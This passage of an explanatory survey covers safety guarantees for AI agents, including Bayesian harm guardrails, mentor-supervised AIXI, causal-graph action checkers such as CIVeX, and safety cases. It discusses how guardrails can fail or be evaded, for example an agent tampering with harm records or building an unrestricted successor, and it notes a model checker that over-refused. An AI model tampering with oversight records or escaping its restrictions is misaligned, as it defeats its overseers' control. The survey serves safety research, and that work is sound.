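The robust policy maximises exactly this quantity, so it could not have done worse on it. The results show the size of its advantage, which was very large in the sepsis problem. But the robust policy didn't always have better average outcomes. After a catastrophic sepsis sequence, the Gumbel-max policy did better on average, though neither policy reliably improved on what had happened. Computing the bounds was 4 to 251 times faster than estimating the Gumbel-max probabilities.

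The guarantee requires known transition probabilities and no hidden confounders. If either condition fails, the true reward could fall below the supposed worst case.

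## AI agents acting on an uncertain model of the world (from 2024)

The methods above mostly choose from options listed in advance. An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by taking many actions on its own, can propose actions nobody anticipated, and no one can test them all beforehand. Since 2024, researchers have looked for guarantees that hold even when the agent, or a program that checks its actions, relies on a model of the world that may be wrong.

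### A bound on the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a "guardrail", a program that checks each action just before the agent takes it. The guardrail has a list of world models, each of which assigns a probability to every possible observation and to harm, a yes-or-no event. It starts with a prior probability for each model and updates it as data arrive, so that a model's posterior probability is proportional to its prior times the probability the model gave to the data. Because the models can differ in causal structure and in mechanisms, the posterior can represent uncertainty about both.

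Suppose an agent proposes to delete a folder of old files, and harm means losing data for good. The guardrail has three models:

| Model | Posterior | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing uses the files | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| A monthly program still reads them | 0.09 | 0.2 | 0.018 |
| They are the only copy of live records | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.009 |

The products add up to about 0.028, which is the average probability of harm. A guardrail that compares this average with a limit of 0.05 would allow the deletion. But if the files are the only copy, the true probability of harm is 0.9.

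Bengio and colleagues compare the models to a committee whose members each have a theory that fits the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the members vote, the majority may overrule the one who is right. The committee's highest estimate of harm is never too low, but relying on it would let one member with a far-fetched theory block any action. They therefore look for the most cautious model that is still plausible, and they define "plausible" differently for two kinds of data.

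If the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the bound comes from the model with the largest product of posterior and harm probability. In the example this is the monthly program, so the bound is 0.2. After some number of observations N, the bound is provably always at least the true probability of harm. But N depends on which model is true, so nobody can tell when it has been reached. Pointwise consistency in learning graphs has the same weakness.

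The theorem also requires that no two models imply the same distribution of data. This excludes the typical causal problem, in which two models fit the data equally well but disagree about the effect of an action. More data of the same kind does not change the ratio of the two models' probabilities from its prior value.

### The bound for an agent that changes its own data

An agent's actions affect what it observes next, so its observations are usually not independent. For this general case, the guardrail sorts the models from most to least probable. It keeps a model if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that model and all the models above it. The bound is the highest probability of harm among the models it keeps, as in maximin.

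In the example, the fraction is 0.09/0.99 ≈ 0.091 for the monthly program and 0.01/1 = 0.01 for the only copy. With α = 0.05, the guardrail drops the only-copy model and the bound is 0.2. With α = 0.01 or less, it keeps all three models and the bound is 0.9.

Let P(true) be the prior probability of the true model. The theorem is:

If α < δ · P(true), then with probability at least 1 − δ, the bound is at or above the true probability of harm for every action at every step.

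The proof uses the fact that the inverse of the true model's posterior does not rise on average as data arrive. A positive quantity with this property has probability at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true model's posterior never falls below δ times its prior. Since that bound is more than α, the guardrail then always keeps the true model, and the highest probability of harm among the kept models is at least the true probability. As with the rule of acting only if all the graphs agree, the other models can be completely wrong without making the bound on harm too low.

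Choosing α is difficult. If the three models had equal priors and δ were 0.01, α would have to be below 0.0033, so the guardrail would keep all three and block the deletion of the folder. With a million equally probable models, α would have to be below 10⁻⁸. The guardrail would then keep many far-fetched models, and any one of them could block an action.

Unlike the theorem for independent data, this one allows models that fit the data equally well. Bengio and colleagues give an example with two models, one that predicts when harm occurs and one that predicts when the system records harm. Their predictions match as long as the recording works. If α is small enough, the guardrail very probably keeps both models, so it can block an agent's first attempt to tamper with the record, provided that the model that predicts actual harm counts tampering as harm.

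### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a bandit problem in which high rewards are dangerous. Each of the ten actions has a random set of up to ten features, and a hidden list determines which features count toward the reward. The reward is the number of those features the chosen action has, plus random noise. An episode ends after 25 steps, or earlier if a reward exceeds a set threshold and the bandit "explodes". At the start, all 1,024 possible lists are equally probable.

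The guardrail for the general case was very sensitive to α. With α near zero, it rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. With α near one, it rejected few actions and the agent often died. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged over the models. The guardrail for independent data, whose assumptions don't hold here, was about as cautious as the general one with a low α.

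For the theorem to hold with 95% probability in this problem, α must be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. Above 1/1,024, there is no guarantee. For actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, the guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the danger.

Even a guardrail that used the true model often let the agent die when the limit on the risk of death was 10% per action. Twenty-five actions that each carry a 10% risk have a 93% chance of causing at least one death, so limiting each action to 10% does not keep the risk of the whole task below 10%.

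### When the true model is not on the list

If the true model has no prior weight, no positive α satisfies the condition, and the general theorem doesn't apply. Bengio and colleagues note that, with independent data, the posterior then concentrates on the models closest to the truth in KL divergence. These models predict the data as well as any other candidate, but they can be wrong about harm.

Suppose deleting the folder would trigger a clean-up script that wipes the whole server, and none of the three models includes this script. The longer the agent watches the folder and sees nothing use it, the closer the posterior of the "nothing uses the files" model gets to 1. The guardrail's estimated probability of harm then falls towards 0.001, although deleting the folder is certain to cause harm.

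Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, replace the list with one approximate model and a limit on its error. They prove that a planner can come within ε of the best achievable social welfare if, for every state and action, the KL divergence between the true and predicted outcomes is below

ε²(1 − γ)⁴ / (8W²)

Here γ is the weight of each period relative to the one before, and W is the range of possible total welfare. If welfare in each period lies between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9, W is 10. The theorem guarantees coming within a tenth of that range only if the divergence is below about 0.0000001. For an event with a true probability of 50%, this allows an error of about 0.025 percentage points. A rougher model might be good enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

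Because the condition is so hard to meet, Berdoz and Wattenhofer also define a weaker goal. They call a policy "safe" if it avoids actions that might lead to a state from which no policy could produce a satisfactory result.

### An agent with little to gain and much to lose

Another response is to put almost every possible environment on the list. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) modifies AIXI, a theoretical agent that averages over every environment a computer program could simulate. An environment that takes n bits to describe gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler environments count for more.

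The agent's actual rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but its prior also allows a reward of −L, where L is large. After a long run of high rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying something new and a lot to lose. If it gives probability p to receiving −L for ever, the value of its best plan is at most

(1 − p) · 1 + p · (−L) = 1 − (L + 1)p

With L = 999, this reaches −1 when p is 0.2%. Whenever the value is −1 or lower, a mentor (a policy the designers trust, such as a human operator) chooses the next action. Mentors also take over at random times, less and less often, so the agent can learn from what they do.

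New events lower the value because the prior includes environments that match everything observed so far but give −L forever once a certain event happens. No data can count against these environments until the event happens. The simpler the event is to describe, the more weight they have.

Let E be an event that a program of K(E) bits can recognise from the history up to and including the agent's latest action. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that there is a constant C such that, if

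L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

the agent never causes E on its own before a mentor has done so. One mistake by a mentor doesn't lift the restriction if L is more than about five times this minimum. If L is 1,000 times the minimum, E has to happen at least 36 times before the agent can cause it without a mentor.

This guarantee holds with certainty and covers all sufficiently simple events at once, so nobody has to list the dangers. Its proof doesn't depend on the prior weight of the true environment, unlike the bound on harm in Bengio and colleagues' general theorem.

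The guarantee is weaker for outcomes than for actions. The agent's own action completes the deletion of a system folder, so the guarantee can cover it. A server failure shows up only in the next observation, so the agent may cause the first failure, after which the mentor immediately takes over.

Safety also conflicts with performance. Each extra bit in an event's description doubles the L required, so an event with a 100-bit description requires an L of at least 10³⁰ times 2^C. A separate theorem shows that the agent does about as well as its best mentor on all but roughly T^(2/3) of the first T steps, but the error bound behind this result grows with L². With L = 999, a single mentor and a prior weight of 37% on the true environment, that bound is uninformative for the first 10²¹ steps.

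No computer can run the agent exactly, and Ebtekar and Cohen report no experiments. They acknowledge that the mentors must be safe even in situations the agent has created, and that the agent avoids harmless as well as dangerous novelty. The agent might also build a successor without the same restrictions, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

### Whether capable agents learn causal models

These proposals give the agent or its guardrail an explicit prior over world models. Many AI systems are trained without such a prior but may still learn a causal model if they need it to perform well. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that sufficiently robust agents must learn one.

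In this setting, an agent sees some variables, makes one decision and receives a utility that depends on the decision and the environment. A shift is an intervention that changes a variable in the environment, for example by fixing its value. The agent knows which shift has occurred. If its regret is at most δ under all such shifts and all random mixtures of them, an observer can reconstruct an approximate causal model from its decisions. The model covers every variable that directly or indirectly affects the utility. If the regret is zero, the model is exact. For small δ, the errors in the model's probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and weak causal links may be missing.

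The proof looks for mixtures at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent chooses between two drugs. Under shift 1, an observer already knows that drug A is worse than drug B by 0.1. Under shift 2, drug A is better by an unknown amount g. The observer tells the agent that shift 2 will occur with probability p and shift 1 otherwise, then varies p. If the agent switches to drug A at p = 0.25, the two drugs must be equally good at that point:

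0.25g = 0.75 × 0.1, so g = 0.3

By repeating this with many mixtures, the observer can work out all the probabilities and arrows.

The theorem holds for almost all environments with finitely many variables and values. It requires that the best decision depend on something the agent can't see, and that the decision affect only the utility, not the rest of the environment. The second condition excludes agents whose actions change what happens next, although Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to them.

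The theorem implies that no training method can make an agent this robust if its data don't determine the causal graph. In the earlier survey of training, test scores and wages, three graphs fit the records equally well. Without further assumptions, an agent that learns only from those records isn't guaranteed to have low regret under every shift in the three variables.

None of this shows that a robust agent is safe. Regret measures how well an agent achieves whatever utility it has. An agent that chose the treatments that kill the most patients in every hospital would need the same causal knowledge as one that tries to save them. Richens and Everitt also prove that a correct causal model is enough to find the best policy for any utility defined on its variables, including harmful ones. The theorem about robust agents assumes low regret, so it can't show that a particular system will behave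 well after a shift.

### Predicting an agent from its behaviour

Richens and Everitt's observer sees the agent's decisions under an enormous range of shifts, but a developer usually has data from only a few environments. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what a developer can infer from such data about the agent's decisions in other environments. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility according to an internal causal model that correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the training environment.

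In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1. The developers then want to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes everyone's blood pressure at a level that 40% of patients had in training. Two internal models fit the training data exactly. In the first, treatment 1 succeeds for 80% of the new patients and treatment 0 for 20%. In the second, treatment 1 succeeds for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%. The AI would choose treatment 1 under the first model and treatment 0 under the second, and the developers can't tell which model it has.

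The limits of the prediction come from bounds like those Manski proposed in 1990. In training, 40% of all patients given treatment 1 had the relevant blood pressure and a good outcome. The other 60% had a different blood pressure, so the data don't show how they would do with the second drug. The AI's expected success rate can therefore be anything from 0.4 to 1 for treatment 1, and from 0.2 to 0.8 for treatment 0. Its preference for treatment 1 over treatment 0 lies between 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the developers can't rule out either choice. The ranges would be narrower if more patients in training had had the relevant blood pressure.

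Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer can rule out a decision exactly when the bounds imply that another one is better in every internal model that fits the data. Data from several environments can tighten the bounds. But the observer cannot rule out any decision if they know only that some mechanism will change, and not how, or if the agent pursues its own goal, with no known connection to the measured one.

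They also consider whether behaviour reveals what an agent expects about fairness and harm. They measure fairness by how much a person's expected outcome would change if the person had belonged to another group. The range of values consistent with the agent's behaviour always has a width of 1 and includes zero, so an observer can never show from behaviour alone that the agent expects its decision to be unfair, or that it expects the decision to be nearly fair.

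Behaviour gives useful bounds on counterfactual harm, but the printed formula can't be right. If all patients recover under both actions, the formula gives a harm rate of 100%, when the true rate is zero. The correct bounds are those Dawid and Senn derive for a randomised trial.

### Checking each action against a causal graph

The alternative to inferring an agent's internal model is to check its actions against a graph that people have supplied. Rovai (2026), in *CIVeX*, proposes this for language agents that use software tools, for instance to restart a service or change a database. A command can be valid and permitted and still have a bad effect. CIVeX gives one of four verdicts on each proposed action:

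- "Execute" if the graph makes the effect identifiable, a 95% lower confidence bound on the effect is at least zero (or another threshold), and the cost is acceptable.
- "Reject" if the effect is identifiable but the lower bound or the cost fails the test.
- "Experiment" if the effect is not identifiable but a trial would be cheap and reversible.
- "Abstain" in all other cases.

In Rovai's example, an agent proposes adding an index to a database table to make it faster. According to the graph, the only common causes of adding an index and of the time saved are the numbers of queries and writes, and the logs record both. After adjusting for them, CIVeX estimates a saving of 3.10 milliseconds with a lower bound of 2.85, so it lets the agent proceed. If the graph also contained a common cause that the logs did not record, CIVeX would call for an experiment or abstain.

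The guarantee is that

P( CIVeX executes the action and the action is harmful ) ≤ α

where α is 5% for a 95% bound. It requires a correct graph, a valid confidence bound, enough variation in past actions, and no effect of one case on another. With several candidate graphs, CIVeX executes an action only if the lower bound passes under all of them.

Rovai sometimes describes this as a limit on the share of executed actions that are harmful, but the formula limits harmful executions as a share of all proposals. In one of the tests below, CIVeX executed 39.4% of proposals, so the guarantee alone would allow about one in eight executed actions to be harmful.

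Rovai tested CIVeX on 1,890 simulated cases from six kinds of software task. In 840 of them, a strong hidden confounder made harmful actions look helpful and vice versa. The credit for a correct decision in the table depends on the size of the effect. Refusing a harmful action also earns credit, so a checker that always refuses still scores above zero.

| Method | Harmful actions executed, moderate confounding | Score | Harmful actions executed, strong confounding | Score |
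|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge of effects | 0% | 2.90 | 0% | 2.76 |
| CIVeX | 0% | 2.29 | 0% | 2.23 |
| CIVeX without experiments | 0% | 2.04 | 0% | 0.99 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 as the checker | 0.2% | 2.28 | 0% | 1.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the checker | 2.3% | 2.08 | 1.0% | 1.82 |
| Rule based on correlations in the logs | 0% | 2.90 | 28.3% | −0.27 |
| Always refuse | 0% | 1.43 | 0% | 0.99 |

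The two Claude models received the same graph, a summary of the data, and instructions to reason step by step. Opus was nearly as good as CIVeX under moderate confounding but refused too often when confounding was strong.

Without experiments, CIVeX does no better under strong confounding than a checker that always refuses. Whenever CIVeX requested an available experiment, the benchmark supplied simulated results from an ideal randomised trial. A real agent would have to run the trial itself, and some of the trial actions could do harm.

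Every case also came with a single graph, so the benchmark didn't test the rule for several candidate graphs. Rovai tested wrong graphs only by marking known confounders as hidden. This makes CIVeX more cautious, and the share of correct executions fell from 32.4% to 17.9%, with no harmful executions. Leaving a real hidden confounder out of the graph is the dangerous mistake, because CIVeX would then treat the effect as identifiable and calculate its lower bound from biased logs. In the cases with strong confounding, the bias was large enough to reverse the apparent effect, so harmful actions could have passed.

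After zero harmful executions in 1,890 cases, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.16% if the cases are independent. However, Rovai generated the cases in seven batches and recommends a more cautious calculation that treats each batch as one observation, which gives an upper limit of 43%. On a separate benchmark with real family data and simulated outcomes, CIVeX approved a harmful treatment in 10 of 7,470 cases, compared with 487 for a rule that treats everyone.

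### Theorems and safety cases

To rely on any of these theorems, a developer has to show that its assumptions hold for a particular system. This is part of making a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. New evidence about the system can overturn a safety case even if the theorems it cites are still valid. A safety case for an agent that uses CIVeX could cite the 5% bound, but it would also have to argue that the graph is correct, that the experiments are safe to run, and that 5% is an acceptable risk for the actions in question.
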